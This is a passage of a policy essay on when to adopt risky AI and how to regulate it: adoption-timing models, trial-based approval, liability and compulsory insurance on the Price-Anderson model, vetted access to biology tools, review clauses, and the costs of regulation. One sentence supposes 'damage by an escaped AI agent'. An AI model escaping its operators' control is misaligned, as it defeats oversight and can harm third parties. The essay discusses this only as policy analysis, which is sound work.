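An industry should switch to the new technology when the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. A coming disaster has about a 5% chance of arriving in any year, and when it arrives, an industry has a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% yearly chance of a lasting loss. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after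 40.

By these figures, if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the safest industries should begin using it after about 18 years and the whole economy should have adopted it after about 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, the safest industries should start sooner, but full adoption should take almost 60 years. Full adoption takes longer because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay is a small loss when the future looks very rich. This result holds only if the damage would exceed the benefits. For smaller harms, a faster-improving technology should spread sooner.

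Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) shows what happens if people learn only by using it. For example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 each period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3). But if using it reveals whether it is harmful and people can then stop, they have a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, for an average total gain of 0.4. If they cannot stop, they lose 0.2 on average in both periods.

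Gans's argument works for harms that start small and can be undone, such as those from software that gives doctors poor advice. It doesn't work for releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the first clear evidence might be the pandemic itself, and nobody can recall published weights. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument fits that case better, but they assume that the technology was either dangerous or safe from the start, so years without a disaster are reassuring. New AI models arrive every few months, so five years without a disaster from weaker models are little evidence about the next one, and laboratory testing is more informative than waiting.

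Governments can also slow adoption selectively. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping a technology out of the most dangerous uses until it has proved fairly safe, while allowing it freely elsewhere. Taxes could discourage risky uses, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) argues that taxes alone are not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot see what each one believes. The paper proposes that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial, and use the trial's results to decide whether to approve the product or withdraw it.

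### Liability and compulsory insurance

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a technology too early because other people bear much of the damage. Liability makes a company pay for that damage, which gives it a reason to be careful but leaves it free to decide how. Compulsory insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, and an insurer can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them.

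The best-known model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims for anything beyond it. After a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless.

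Shared payments give each nuclear operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million, American operators founded an organization to inspect one another's plants. Pooling payments in the same way could give AI developers a reason to report a careless rival. However, there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more.

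The fund is far too small for the catastrophes that matter most. At the official value of a life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost almost 90 times as much as the fund could cover. Removing the liability cap would not provide the missing money. Japan does not cap its nuclear operators' liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay for the 2011 disaster, and the state had to rescue it.

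A company also has little financial reason to prevent damage it could never pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1.42 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1.42 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. It would gain nothing by spending more than that on prevention. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, since companies can still pay for those. This would help only if such an accident happens before a catastrophe does.

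Courts would also have trouble deciding who caused an engineered pandemic. The attacker might have used several AI models, a textbook and DNA from an unregulated supplier. Insurers have no past cases to base prices on. Liability therefore seems well suited to moderate harms, such as damage by an escaped AI agent, but governments still need to regulate the largest dangers in advance.

### Trusted access and rules that expire

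Trusted access means vetting users, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for biology. It works well when most of the benefit comes from a small, identifiable group. Suppose vetted researchers produce 90% of the medical benefit of some biological AI tool, and one in five potential attackers could pass the vetting. Limiting the tool to vetted users would keep 90% of the benefit and remove 80% of the danger. A ban would also remove the remaining danger, but all of the benefit would be lost.

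Vetting can let dangerous people through. If the FBI was right, the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist who had already passed a background check. Vetting can also exclude honest people, especially researchers in poor countries and those without a well-known employer. A public body could issue a single credential that several AI companies and DNA suppliers accept, so that a researcher does not depend on one company's judgement. Applicants would get a decision by a set deadline and have a right of appeal.

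Governments also have to decide when to act. *Radical Optionality* describes the dilemma: rules written too early may be badly designed and hold back useful work, while rules written too late may have little effect. An expiry date makes an early rule less risky because lawmakers have to review it. But a useful rule can lapse because nobody renews it. In July 2023, Congress allowed the expiry of the federal programme that protected high-risk chemical plants against terrorism. Other temporary rules become permanent in practice. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years and has since extended it to 2065.

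For safeguards against irreversible harm, a compulsory review seems better than automatic expiry, because the protection stays in place if lawmakers do nothing. Officials should set the tests for the review in advance. One test could repeat the laboratory trial in which about 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. After seeing that result, forecasters expected a repeat in 2030 to find about 11%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If half of the participants succeeded, the forecasters would put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 1.3%. By the break-even rule, that would justify spending about $14 billion a year more than a risk of 0.3% does. A result near 5% would be a reason to relax some restrictions.

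### Costs that are easy to leave out

A break-even calculation can understate the harm a measure does, because the largest harms are hard to value in money. The experts thought that a package including closed weights would remove most of the added biological risk. But closed weights also leave a few companies in control of tools that many scientists need. A government that can withdraw those companies' licences could press them to favour its friends or monitor its critics. At worst, this could lead to a permanent dictatorship, so containment itself creates some of the extreme risk.

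Nobody can put a reliable probability on that outcome, but some safeguards concentrate less power than others. Masks and clean air give nobody control over anyone. DNA screening gives suppliers and a federal agency some control over a narrow set of orders. Licensing all advanced AI or monitoring the whole population gives officials far more control. When two measures reduce the risk by similar amounts, a government has good reason to pay extra for the one that is harder to abuse.

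Regulation can also protect established companies from competition. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would take 0.04% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, but 40% from one with $50 million. Regulators often depend on large companies for technical advice, and officials may hope to work for them later. This can lead to regulatory capture, which can produce rules that are expensive for newcomers but do little for safety. A government can reduce this risk by hiring its own experts, publishing its contacts with companies and offering small developers free testing. It can also base duties on what a model can do, so that new companies with harmless products avoid most of the cost.

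The harm from delaying cures is easier to value in dollars, although nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. At the official value of $14.2 million per life, a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year is worth $142 billion a year. Delaying it by one month would lead to about 830 deaths, a loss of nearly $12 billion, which is about as much as the experts' whole package of safeguards would save in a year. The safeguards can still be worth having if they rarely delay such drugs, but a rule that slows biological research in general could easily do more harm than good.

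The select agent rules are a warning that the burden of regulation can build up. Research on anthrax and Ebola produced far fewer papers per dollar after the rules tightened, though the rules were probably only part of the cause. Governments usually count the applications they refuse, but they should also measure how long approved projects wait and ask researchers which projects they abandoned.
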